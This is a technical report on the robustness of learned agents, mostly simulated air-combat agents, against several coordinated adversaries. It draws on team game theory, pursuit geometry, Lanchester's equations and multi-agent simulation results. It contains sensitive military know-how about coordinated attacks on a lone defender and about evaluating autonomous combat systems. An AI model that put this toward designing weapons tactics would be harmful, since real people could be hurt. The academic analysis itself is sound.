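# Robustness of Learned Agents Against Several Simultaneous Adversaries, and How to Test It

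## What does it mean for a learned agent to be robust against several adversaries?

A learned agent is a control system that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired in training, instead of one that engineers wrote by hand, as in older control systems. Examples include some programs that play Go and poker, and software that learned to fly a fighter aircraft through millions of simulated fights. An adversary is another actor in the same situation whose success is the agent's failure. Robustness is how well the agent's performance holds up when opponents or conditions differ from those in training. Researchers use the word in several senses, and an agent can be robust in one sense but fragile in another.

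Much of the military research concerns air combat. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, counted 3 Google Scholar entries from 2017 with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title, and 38 from 2024. In the well-known AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, a learned agent clearly beat a graduate of the US Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. They fought one-on-one with guns only, so it is hard to infer how the agent would have done against two opponents.

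### How the agent learns

These agents learn through reinforcement learning, which runs as a loop. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a version in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, then observes the next state and a single number, the reward. For a fighter aircraft, the observation might be its own speed and height plus whatever the radar shows. The action is a turn, a climb or a missile shot. The reward might be 1 for each attacker shot down, minus 1 for the loss of the aircraft, and 0 otherwise.

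An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Training works toward this goal by adjusting the numbers so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely. Training takes a lot of computing. According to Pierron and Lahire, the Lockheed Martin team that came second in the AlphaDogfight Trials needed nearly a month to train its low-level manoeuvring policies.

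Training gives the policy no information about opponents it never faces, so the choice of training opponents matters a great deal. Engineers can script them by hand. A common alternative is self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. Self-play doesn't require a hand-written opponent, and the opponent improves along with the agent.

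Self-play can cycle without making an agent harder to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat its previous version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, yet the last is no harder to beat than the first. Murphy notes that in zero-sum games (one side's gain is the other's loss) with perfect information, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. In other games, it can cycle and produce policies that are easy to exploit.

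### Acting on guesses

Perfect information requires that every player can see the whole state of the game. Air combat is much more like poker, which lacks perfect information, than like Go, which has it.

Suppose a learned aircraft is defending against two attackers, and its radar covers only a cone ahead of it. Attacker 1 is inside the cone. Attacker 2 left it twenty seconds ago and may since have turned toward the defender, climbed or flown away. A policy that reacts only to the current radar picture would behave as if attacker 2 did not exist. As Murphy explains, the action should depend on everything the agent has observed and done. The ideal summary of that history is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every situation the history leaves open. Finding the best policy based on belief states is very hard, whatever the computational method. Engineers therefore often settle for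 a recurrent network, whose memory holds a rough summary of the past. Such policies often work well, though Murphy adds that they typically do not plan actions to gather information. In this example, turning the radar to look for attacker 2 would be such an action.

How much an agent has to infer depends on the simulator. Pierron and Lahire found that many earlier studies, among them Lockheed Martin's, gave the agent the full state, including the opponent's. A 2023 simulation by Kong and colleagues limited each aircraft's radar to a restricted cone with a range of 20 nautical miles, and teammates could exchange messages only within 6,000 feet of each other. A policy trained with the full state has never had to infer missing information, so its win rate is weak evidence of how it would perform with real radar.

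The distance of the fight also matters. Within visual range, aircraft are close enough to see each other, and manoeuvring largely decides the outcome. Beyond visual range, aircraft find their opponents with sensors and fire missiles at them from afar. *BVR Sim* (2026), which presents an open simulator for beyond-visual-range combat, describes decisions at this distance as delayed and often irreversible. For example, if attacker 2 reappears after the defender has fired a missile at attacker 1, the defender cannot take the missile back.

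### Four conditions under one name

"Multiple adversaries" covers at least four conditions, and results from one of them do not carry over to the others without further argument.

The mildest case is several independent attackers, each following its own rule and ignoring the others. Two scripted aircraft that both fly straight at the defender are an example. If the attackers' rules are fixed, the defender can treat them as part of the environment, and the problem is formally the same as learning to act alone in a more complicated environment.

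Coordinated opponents follow a common plan or communicate while acting. For example, one attacker shows itself and turns away to draw the defender's radar, while a second comes in from the side. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) analyzes the extreme case, where it assumes that all the other agents are centrally controlled to produce the worst outcome for one agent. The theory of such teams explains why two coordinated attackers can be more than twice as bad as one.

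In team-against-team engagements, the defender has partners. This is the usual set-up for multi-agent studies of air combat, and Pierron and Lahire report that studies frequently rely on symmetric engagements with identical aircraft. Training is harder in one respect, because it is difficult to work out which aircraft deserves credit for a win, but each aircraft also has help. A high win rate at two against two is therefore poor evidence of how well a lone defender would do against two attackers.

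Finally, opponents may deceive sensors or communications, for instance by jamming radar, creating false echoes or disrupting messages between teammates. This changes what the agent observes as well as what happens, and it can occur under any of the other conditions. Pierron and Lahire found that many studies assume perfect or nearly perfect communication within a team, and that the resulting algorithms have not yet been tested on degraded or contested links.

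### Three measures of robustness

Let J be the expected result of a fight, such as the probability that the defender survives. J depends on the defender's policy π and on the strategies s₁, …, sₖ of the k attackers, where a strategy is an attacker's complete rule for mapping observations to actions. In the running example, k is 2.

One measure is the average result over a set of opponents:

average(π) = Σ p(s₁, …, sₖ) · J(π, s₁, …, sₖ)

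Here p is the weight of each combination of strategies, and the sum Σ runs over all combinations in the set. Most published win rates are averages of this kind, with weights determined by which opponents the experimenters happened to use.

The worst-case value drops the weights and takes the combination that hurts most:

worst(π) = min J(π, s₁, …, sₖ), over all joint strategies (s₁, …, sₖ)

The minimum is taken over joint strategies, so all k attackers can change their behaviour at once while π stays fixed. A radio link between the attackers enlarges the set of joint strategies, because attacker 1's strategy can then depend on what attacker 2 sees. The minimum over this larger set is never higher than the minimum without the link.

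Exploitability compares that figure with what was achievable. It is the gap between the best guarantee any policy could offer and the guarantee that this one offers:

exploitability(π) = max worst(π′) − worst(π), with the maximum over all policies π′

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding definition for two-player zero-sum games and calls the opponent who achieves the minimum the best response. Many texts, including Murphy's, average the figure over both players, but a tester who cares about the defender needs only the defender's half. The definition also applies to several attackers if they are treated as one player with one goal.

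An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. The entries are the defender's chances of survival under two policies. Each of the two attackers either comes head-on or flanks, and the average weights the four combinations equally.

| Policy | Both head-on | Only attacker 1 flanks | Only attacker 2 flanks | Both flank | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
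| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Policy A has a higher average than policy B but a much lower minimum. If A and B were the only policies available, the best guarantee would be B's 0.60, because choosing A some of the time at random would lower the result against the double flank. A's exploitability would therefore be 0.40 and B's zero. The better choice for a commander depends on the enemy. If the other three combinations are equally common, A has the higher average until double flanks make up 40 per cent of all fights, but an enemy who has studied A would use the double flank every time.

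The table also shows how varying one attacker at a time can mislead a tester. When both attackers approach policy A head-on, the defender's chances are 0.90. If only one attacker switches to flanking, they rise to 0.95, presumably because the defender can deal with the separated attackers one after the other. If both switch, they drop to 0.20. A tester who starts from the head-on case and changes one attacker at a time would miss this drop and conclude that head-on is the worst A will ever face. The usual definition of exploitability misses it for the same reason when the attackers count as separate players. *ApproxED* (2023), for example, defines exploitability by how much players can gain from changing strategy unilaterally.

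Even in games with a single opponent, match results reveal little about an agent's worst case. Timbers and colleagues used a standard method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a very small two-player poker game. The agent lost 0.72 points a game against one strong program. Against the best response it would lose 2.39, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than the 2.37 that a player who acts at random would lose.

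They could compute that figure exactly because the game is tiny. They write that the same computation is barely feasible for a full-size poker variant with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and out of reach for Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷⁰. It is surely also out of reach for air combat with continuous positions and two attackers. Testers have to search for damaging opponents instead, and each one they find sets an upper limit on the worst-case value, which may lie anywhere below that limit.

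Agents with the same low worst-case value can differ greatly in skill. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness.

Robustness also depends on which adversary strategies the minimum is taken over. An adversary that cares only about the defender's loss may do things no real opponent would do. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives the example of a small game in which one adversary action always gives the victim a payoff of -1. The adversary picks it every time, against its own interest in the game, and the victim learns nothing because no policy does well against it. Ramming is a similar case in air combat. Cheap drones might well ram the defender, but crewed fighters almost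 certainly would not, so the right set of strategies depends on who is attacking. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* takes a middle course by letting the other agents conspire only through actions that are also optimal for their own tasks.

Some papers use "robust" in yet another sense. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the robust value as the worst case over uncertain dynamics, meaning how the surroundings respond to given actions. This kind of robustness helps an aircraft trained in a simulator with slightly inaccurate drag, but it doesn't protect against a cleverer opponent.

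### Terms from testing and supervision

Verification means showing, by proof or by test, that a system meets a stated specification, such as that the defender never descends below a set height. Validation means checking whether the system and its specification suit the job in the real world. A defender could always stay above its minimum height and still be useless in a fight. The armed forces use the term "test and evaluation" for the organised trials in which they judge whether a system works and is fit for use. These trials are made up of scenarios, each a complete test situation with its own starting positions, equipment, conditions and opponents' behaviour.

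A defender with a human in the loop needs a person's approval for each action, so it could not fire at either attacker until someone agreed. A defender with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Neither arrangement is enough for meaningful human control, which also requires that people are informed and remain responsible for the use of force.

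## Why are several adversaries harder to withstand than one?

Game theory, the geometry of pursuit and the mathematics of attrition each explain part of the difficulty. In game theory, the difficulty arises because opponents choose their actions together. In pursuit it arises from their positions, and in attrition from their shooting at the same time. The models are very simple, so their numerical results illustrate how each effect works but do not predict the outcome of a real fight.

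### What a defender can guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, a defender can look for the strategy with the best worst-case result, and the attacker can look for the strategy that most limits the defender's best result. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that these two results are equal, provided both players may choose at random. Their shared level is called the value of the game. Iimura (2024) explains in *On the team-maxmin equilibria* that all equilibria of such a game therefore have the same value, and that a player can take its strategy from any of them. A defender can therefore compute one equilibrium strategy in advance and get at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does.

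With a third player this guarantee disappears, because an equilibrium only rules out gains by a player who changes strategy alone. A single opponent can only change alone, but two opponents can change together. Iimura reports that von Stengel and Koller (1997) had already stressed in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* that a lone player's equilibrium strategy against a team is vulnerable to such joint changes.

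They studied what researchers now call adversarial team games, in which several players with identical payoffs face one player whose goal is the opposite of theirs. Most papers on these games are written from the team's point of view and call the lone player "the adversary". In the running example, however, the attackers form the team and the lone player is the defender.

### Two attackers and three corridors

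Suppose a defender has to fly home through one of three corridors. Two attackers each pick a corridor to wait in, without seeing which one the defender takes. They shoot it down only if both are in its corridor. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) uses the general version of this game, in which k attackers win only if they all pick the same approach as the defender, out of m possible approaches.

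Let the attackers first choose independently, each rolling its own die. They may agree on the probabilities beforehand, but not on the outcome of the rolls. If attacker 1 picks corridor a with probability p₁(a) and attacker 2 picks it with probability p₂(a), they can count on

guaranteed chance = min p₁(a) · p₂(a), over the three corridors a

because the defender may happen to take the corridor where they are least likely to meet. The best they can do is to give every corridor a probability of 1/3, which guarantees 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9. To see that nothing beats this, note that each attacker's three probabilities add up to 1, so their product is at most (1/3)³. The product of all six is then at most (1/3)⁶. If the attackers had more than 1/9 in every corridor, the product of all six would be more than (1/9)³, which is the same number as (1/3)⁶. With k attackers and m approaches, the same argument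 gives 1/mᵏ.

*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) describes the team-maxmin equilibrium as a random strategy for each team member, chosen so that the team's lowest expected payoff over all the lone player's responses is as high as possible. Von Stengel and Koller proved that this equilibrium always exists and that no other equilibrium is better for the team.

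If the attackers jointly pick one of the three corridors with equal probability before take-off and both fly to it, they will both be in the defender's corridor with probability 1/3, whatever the defender does. The defender can limit their chance of success to 1/3 by choosing its own corridor uniformly at random, so 1/3 is the value of the game for attackers with a common plan. With m corridors the value is 1/m, regardless of how many attackers have to meet in the defender's corridor.

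Theorists call the common die shared randomness, and Celli and Gatti model it as a "correlation device". The device can be as simple as a list of random numbers loaded into both aircraft before take-off, so radio silence is no evidence that the attackers are choosing independently.

Rolling one shared die instead of separate dice multiplies the attackers' chance by m^(k−1), which is 3 in the example and would be 27 with four attackers. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that the factor is never larger in a game with k attackers, m actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Their proof turns the common plan into separate strategies. One team member keeps its probabilities from the plan, each of the others picks evenly among the actions it sometimes used there, and the team's payoff is divided by at most that factor.

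The corridor game is therefore an extreme case, and ordinary games may be much milder. When Celli and Gatti ran their algorithms on randomly generated games, teams lost extremely little by not communicating. It is unclear how much this should reassure a defender, because random payoffs rarely reward two players for arriving at the same place at the same time, as they would in a pincer attack.

The game also shows that an equilibrium can fail to protect the defender when both attackers change strategy together. If all three aircraft pick corridors independently and at random, the defender survives with probability 8/9. None of them can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. If attacker 1 always waits in the first corridor, the defender's chance stays at 8/9 because attacker 2 is there only a third of the time. The same is true if only attacker 2 switches. If both always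 wait in the first corridor, the defender's chance drops to 2/3, and a test that varies one attacker at a time would again miss the drop.

### Attackers who know the policy

In that last case, neither attacker randomized. Attackers need randomness when the defender might learn their habits and adapt, but not when the defender's policy is fixed. Their expected result under any random plan is a weighted average of the results of definite plans, and an average cannot be higher than its largest term, so at least one definite plan does at least as well. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, use the same fact when they let the team that moves second answer deterministically.

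Engineers normally freeze a learned agent's policy after training, so an enemy who has captured a copy or watched enough fights can work out a reply. For example, if two attackers know that the defender picks one of three corridors at random with equal probability, they can agree beforehand to always wait in the first one. They then win a third of the time without a shared source of randomness or any communication during the fight.

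Attackers who can communicate during the fight can act on what their teammates see. Celli and Gatti give an example with a "spy", a team member who can observe but not act. In the corridor game, a spy could see which corridor the defender has entered. This helps the attackers only if the spy can tell them, for example by radio. Both attackers then go where the spy sends them, and they always win. Their joint plan is still deterministic, since each attacker follows the spy's report, but each action now depends on something that only a teammate saw.

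| What the attackers can do | Chance they can guarantee against any defender | Best chance against a known policy that picks corridors at random |
|---|---|---|
| Agree beforehand, roll separate dice | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Agree beforehand, share one die | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Follow a spotter's radio reports | 1 | 1 |

The separate dice cost the attackers a great deal against a defender who might adapt, and nothing at all against a known policy.

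A learned team has a further problem when its members randomise separately. Schulman and Vazirani measured how much a team gains by committing to its strategy last in games with payoffs from −1 to 1. In their example, two teams of two play, and each player picks 0 or 1. A team is united if its members pick the same number. If only one team is united, it wins, and if neither is, the game is a tie. If both are united, one team wins when the two teams' numbers match and the other wins when they differ.

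Suppose one team has to commit first, and its members independently choose 0 with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Either the chance that both choose 0, which is p₁p₂, or the chance that both choose 1, which is (1−p₁)(1−p₂), is at most 1/4. The members of the other team can then all choose the number that loses only to the less likely of these two outcomes. They win at least three quarters of the time, for an average payoff of at least 1/2. The game is symmetric, so either team would get 1/2 by going second and −1/2 by going first. With k players on each team, the payoff for going second rises to 1 − 2^(1−k), which approaches a certain win as k grows. A pair of aircraft with frozen policies has, in effect, gone first. In this game, the defenders can remove the disadvantage of going first by sharing a list of random numbers.

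All of this assumes that the attackers want the same thing. According to *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025), adversarial team games usually assume that the team players have the same utility function and that the game is zero-sum. This seems to describe cheap drones under one command well. It fits two crewed fighters less well if the plan needs one of them to act as bait, since that crew may value its own survival more than the plan allows for.

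### How hard the answer is to compute

In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming can find a safe strategy for the defender in polynomial time, which means that the computation grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game. Against a team, the difficulty of finding a safe strategy depends in a counterintuitive way on how the attackers communicate.

Attackers who can tell each other everything during the game are the most dangerous but also the easiest to analyse. They act like one player who sees whatever any of them sees, so the game reduces to two players. Celli and Gatti show how to build that two-player game and solve it in polynomial time, even as the number of players grows.

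Attackers who plan together but cannot talk afterwards are a harder case. Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games*, use a team of drones as an example. They also convert the game into one with two players, by replacing the team with an imaginary coordinator who knows only what every member knows. The coordinator can't see attacker 1's radar, so it has to give an instruction for each picture the radar might show, for example "climb if the defender is turning left, hold course if the screen is empty". With two possible manoeuvres and ten possible pictures, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete sets of instructions for one attacker at one moment.

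The problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every such game is very unlikely to exist. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more compact way to write the game down, which makes it much faster to solve when team members know nearly the same things. The computation required still grows exponentially with the amount of information that one member has and another lacks.

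If the attackers must also randomize independently, even an approximate answer can be too hard to compute. Basilico and colleagues cite earlier proofs that we should not expect an efficient method for finding the team-maxmin value to within 3/m², even with only two attackers and payoffs of 0 or 1. The exact solution may involve irrational probabilities.

Much recent work asks for less, namely any Nash equilibrium at all. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, complete the picture:

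| Sides | Difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete |

CLS and PPAD are classes of problems that always have a solution, but no known method finds it quickly in every case. PPAD contains CLS, and it is also the class for finding equilibria in general games, where players can have any goals. Two-against-two games are as hard to solve as these general games, even though they involve only two opposed goals. The difference between the last two rows matters in practice. When a team faces one player, the 2023 paper by Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues provides a method whose running time stays manageable if a moderately accurate answer is enough. With two or more players on each side, the 2026 result rules out any such method unless PPAD problems can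 be solved quickly.

The computation can also be hard when the attackers don't interact with each other. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) proves that games whose payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions remain CLS-hard even when the members of one team do not interact among themselves.

These results are also relevant to training. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022), which deals with games played over time, mentions earlier work in which standard learning rules such as gradient descent failed to settle on an equilibrium, even when each player had only two actions. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues suggest that their hardness result explains similar failures in two-against-two games. When self-play cycles in team games, the cause may therefore be the difficulty of computing an equilibrium rather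 than a poor choice of settings.

Hardness results describe the hardest games of a given type, so a particular air-combat problem might be much easier. A program can also play well without a theoretical guarantee, as Pluribus did when it beat professionals at six-player poker. A Nash equilibrium would also not be enough for a lone defender, for the reason the corridor game illustrates. The defender needs the strategy with the best guaranteed result against attackers who coordinate fully. In theory this strategy is easy to compute, at least if the attackers share everything they see, because the time required is polynomial in the size of the game. But air combat is far too large a game for this to be practical.

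### Less room to run

The corridor game has no distances or speeds. In pursuit theory, which has both, a second attacker makes escape harder simply by being in the right place.

Suppose an evader and a faster pursuer both fly in straight lines at constant speed. The Apollonius circle is the set of points that the two would reach at the same moment. The evader gets first to every point inside the circle, and the pursuer gets first to every point outside. If the evader keeps running in one direction, the pursuer can catch it where its path crosses the circle. When the pursuer is λ times as fast and starts at a distance d, the evader can run

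r(θ) = d · (cos θ + √(cos² θ + λ² − 1)) / (λ² − 1)

where θ is the angle between its course and the direction straight away from the pursuer.

If the pursuer is twice as fast as the evader and starts 6 km away, the formula becomes r(θ) = 2 · (cos θ + √(cos² θ + 3)), in kilometres. An evader running straight away (θ = 0°) can cover 2 · (1 + 2) = 6 km before the pursuer can catch it. It can cover 2 · √3, or about 3.5 km, if it runs sideways (θ = 90°), and only 2 km if it runs straight at the pursuer.

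If a second, identical pursuer starts 6 km away on the opposite side, running straight away from one pursuer takes the evader straight towards the other. The evader's best course is then at right angles to the line between them, and it gets about 3.5 km before being caught. A third pursuer, with all three evenly spaced around the evader, cuts this to about 2.6 km. If the second pursuer had started right beside the first, it would have made no difference.

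The two pursuers can converge on the evader without communicating, because each flies to the point where it can intercept the evader and both paths end in the same place. Coordination matters earlier, when the pursuers move to opposite sides of the evader.

When the evader and pursuer are equally fast, the circle becomes a straight line halfway between them. An evader that runs away from a single pursuer is never caught. Two pursuers on opposite sides can't catch it either, because it can run sideways between them forever. But three pursuers placed around it close off a triangle that it cannot leave. The evader would escape in every trial against one or two of these pursuers, so those trials would not reveal that three can trap it.

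The Apollonius circle assumes that both sides are points that can turn on the spot, but an aircraft's turning radius grows with the square of its speed. In a level turn at 5 g, an evader flying at 300 metres per second has a turning radius of about 1.9 km. A pursuer at 600 metres per second has a radius of about 7.5 km, which is more than its starting distance in the example. If the pursuer is pointing the wrong way, or if the evader dodges at the last moment, the pursuer overshoots and has to come round again.

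The mathematician Rufus Isaacs posed a well-known problem about this in *Differential Games* (1965). A fast car with a large turning radius tries to run over a slow but nimble pedestrian. For some combinations of speed and turning radius, the pedestrian can dodge forever, although the circle would predict certain capture.

Turn limits can also hurt the evader, which loses time and often speed in turning to its best course. Missiles also slow down once their motors burn out, and they don't have to touch the target. The 6 km and 3.5 km figures are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds for real aircraft. Still, each attacker leaves the defender some ways out, and the defender needs one that all of them leave open. A hard turn that makes one pursuer overshoot might carry the defender into the path of another.

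### Twice the fire and twice the targets

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester had air fighting in mind when he published his equations in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). They describe two forces that shoot at each other until one of them is gone. Let D be the strength of the defending force and A the strength of the attackers, and let δ and α be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. Then

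dD/dt = −α · A  and  dA/dt = −δ · D

Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. Dividing one side's loss equation by the other's and integrating shows that δD² − αA² stays constant throughout the fight, where D and A are the numbers of units on the two sides and δ and α are the effectiveness of each unit. The sides are evenly matched when δD² = αA². This is called the square law because the condition depends on the square of each side's numbers but only linearly on its effectiveness.

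For one unit facing two, D = 1 and A = 2, so δ has to be 4α. The lone unit must be four times as effective as each opponent to break even, because it takes twice as much fire as it would from one opponent and has twice as many opponents to destroy.

The defender needs only half the advantage if it faces the same two attackers one after the other. The fight with the first reduces δD² from δ to δ − α. To break even with the second, the defender needs δ − α = α, so δ = 2α is enough, compared with 4α when both attack at once.

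Lanchester's equations treat strength as a quantity that wears down smoothly, which suits large forces better than three aircraft. Suppose instead that each aircraft has a constant chance per second of destroying its target, and that the defender's chance is four times each attacker's. The defender wins a duel with probability 4/5, so it survives two attackers in succession with probability 4/5 · 4/5 = 64 per cent. If both attack at once, it has to destroy one while both are firing, with probability 4/6, and then win the remaining duel, with probability 4/5. Its chance of survival falls to about 53 per cent, close to the even odds that the square law gives.

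If all the aircraft are equally effective, one has a 25 per cent chance of beating two opponents in succession but only about a 17 per cent chance of beating two at once, even if the two attackers simply shoot without coordinating. A tester who squared the measured win rate in duels would therefore overestimate the chance of beating two at once.

The evidence from real battles is weak. Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954) found that the equations closely matched American troop strength during the battle for Iwo Jima in 1945. But Engel had estimated the rates from the same battle, and there was no daily record of Japanese losses to check the predictions for that side. Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) used daily figures for both sides. It found that none of the basic versions, including the square law, fitted the data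 particularly well or was consistently better than the rest.

The square law assumes that every unit can always fire at some enemy and that effectiveness never changes, but real forces hide, run out of ammunition and withdraw. In air combat, a second attacker adds less than the law implies if the two get in each other's way or only one is in range, and it can add much more if it attacks by surprise from behind. The law's factor of four is a good reason to expect two attackers to be more than twice as hard to survive as one, but it would be a mistake to use that figure in a test plan.

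### What theory predicts for tests

The main prediction is that an agent's results against one opponent, or against several independent ones, put no lower limit on its results against a team. In the corridor game, a defender who picks a corridor at random always survives a single attacker, because it takes two to shoot it down. It survives 89 per cent of the time against two attackers who choose independently at random, 67 per cent against two who always wait in the same corridor, and never against two who have a spotter and a radio. The defender's policy is the same in all four cases. More trials in the first two would measure those survival rates more precisely but would not help predict the other two.

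The defender's worst-case value against attackers with a radio is also a lower bound on its worst-case value against attackers without one. An extra attacker who can stay out of the way never raises the worst-case value. Neither rule holds for averages. A clumsy third attacker might block the other two and raise the defender's win rate, so adding opponents does not necessarily make a test harder.

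If there is time to test only one multi-attacker condition, the theory supports using attackers that share a plan and can communicate during the fight. The result is a floor on the agent's performance only if the testers have found the most damaging joint behaviour, and the hardness results give little reason to expect that they will. A win rate is also hard to interpret unless testers report the number of attackers, their starting positions, whether they arrived together, and what each could learn from the others.

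## How do learned agents fare against several opponents in simulation?

In simulated fights between equal teams, learned agents have won more than 80 per cent of the time. When outnumbered, they have won anywhere from about half of their fights to almost none. Much of the difference depends on who controls the opponents.

Pierron and Lahire tabulate 22 studies of reinforcement learning for air combat, dated 2019 to 2025. Twelve train a single aircraft, seven train several and three do both, so 10 are at least partly multi-agent. "Multi-agent" here means that several aircraft learn, often in fights between equal teams, not that one aircraft faces several opponents. Pierron and Lahire picked studies they considered representative, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole. Half of the 22 studies do not model radar.

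### The Swiss air-combat studies

Three studies by IDSIA (a research institute in Lugano) and armasuisse (the Swiss defence procurement agency) are especially useful because they report draws and losses as well as wins, and one includes unequal teams.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) simulates two types of aircraft in two dimensions, so they cannot climb or dive. One type turns faster, carries rockets and has a cannon with a 2 km range. The other has no rockets, but its cannon reaches 4.5 km. The fights take place within visual range, although Pierron and Lahire's table lists the study as beyond visual range.

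Each aircraft has one learned policy for fighting and another for escaping. The fighting policy trained in five stages, against opponents that first stood still, then moved at random, then followed a script, then used the policy learned against the script, and finally used randomly picked earlier policies. A separate "commander" policy then learned when each aircraft should escape and which opponent it should attack. Researchers call this split between tactics and flying hierarchical reinforcement learning.

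The commander trained in three-against-three fights. Its opponents used the same kinds of learned flying policies but had no commander. They mostly fought and sometimes switched at random to escaping. Each test consisted of 1,000 fights. A win meant destroying every opponent, a loss meant losing every aircraft, and anything else was a draw.

The commander helped small teams. As teams grew, more fights ended in draws, and wins and losses evened out, roughly as Selmonaj and colleagues would have expected without a commander. They suggest three reasons. The commander observes only the three opponents nearest to each aircraft, opponents can switch suddenly from fighting to escaping, and the random mix of aircraft types sometimes gives one side more of the stronger type.

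A revised version did better. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that their best commander won 63.7 per cent of three-against-three fights, lost 16.2 per cent and drew the rest. It won more than half its fights at every size from two against two to five against five. At ten against ten and fifteen against fifteen, most fights were draws, even though the researchers doubled the time limit. These opponents chose to fight about three quarters of the time. Against opponents that always fought, the commander won only about half its fights and lost more often than it did against the first group.

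The same study tested the escaping policy against the best fighting policy. In more than half of the fights with up to three aircraft a side, no escaping aircraft was shot down, but larger teams did worse. The decline doesn't show that each aircraft was in more danger, because some of it would occur even if the risk to each aircraft stayed the same. If each aircraft independently had an 80 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of losing none would be 64 per cent for two aircraft and 33 per cent for five.

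Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) moved to three dimensions and realistic flight dynamics in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The aircraft were F-16s and A-4s armed only with cannon. They trained the flying policies in one-against-one combat and the commanders in three-against-three combat. In the tests, opponents picked at random among the learned flying policies, with a 70 per cent chance of picking the most aggressive one.

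| Teams | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 against 5 | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| 10 against 10 | 83% | 6% | 11% |

Selmonaj and colleagues set the time limit at ten times its training value because larger fights otherwise ended mostly in draws. The low number of draws at ten against ten, which looks like a big improvement on the flat-world study, is therefore partly due to the longer limit.

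They also trained a single network to fight without a commander, and it won none of its fights at any team size. This network also had a simpler architecture and skipped the staged training, so the comparison can't show how much each of the three differences contributed to the result.

### How a network takes in several opponents

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, but the number of opponents varies. The simplest solution is to reserve a block of inputs, or slot, for each opponent and fill unused slots with zeros. A network with two slots therefore has no inputs for a third opponent. Engineers can add spare slots, but the network will not have learned to use them unless it has trained with that many opponents.

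The Swiss studies give the network information about only the nearest few opponents. This works for any team size, because the number of inputs stays the same. However, the nearest attacker isn't always the most dangerous. Suppose attacker 1 is 4 km away and flying off, while attacker 2 is 6 km away and lining up a shot. A policy that observes only the nearest opponent has no information about attacker 2. The inputs can also change abruptly when two opponents swap places in the distance ranking.

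Attention is a method that takes in any number of opponents. The network computes a score for each one and turns the scores into weights:

weight of opponent j = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σ exp(scoreᵢ), summed over all opponents i

It then passes on a weighted average of its information about them. If a dangerous attacker has a score of 2 and a harmless one has a score of 0, the dangerous one gets 88 per cent of the weight. With nine harmless aircraft instead of one, its share falls to 45 per cent, although it is just as dangerous. Averaging also obscures the number of attackers, because two with nearly the same position and course produce nearly the same average as one. More layers, or an extra input giving the number of opponents, can help with both problems, but only if training includes enough large fights.

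Graph encoders treat each aircraft as a node and pass information along the links between nodes. They can represent relations between attackers, such as two closing in from opposite sides. If each node sums the information it receives, the total preserves the number of attackers, but with more attackers it may exceed any total seen during training. If each node averages instead, the number of attackers is lost again. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from 3 among three aircraft to 55 among eleven.

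Pierron and Lahire list studies that use attention or graphs, including one whose attention layer can handle teams that shrink during a fight, but they don't compare how the methods perform when agents face more opponents than in training.

The May 2025 Swiss study includes a controlled comparison of how many opponents a commander should observe. In three-against-three fights, a commander that observed the two opponents nearest each aircraft won 63.7 per cent of the time, while an otherwise identical one that observed all three won 48.2 per cent. Observing two opponents also worked better in three other versions of the commander, and the average advantage across all four was about 10 percentage points. When one network commanded the whole team at once, the advantage shrank to about 5 points on average and disappeared in one version.

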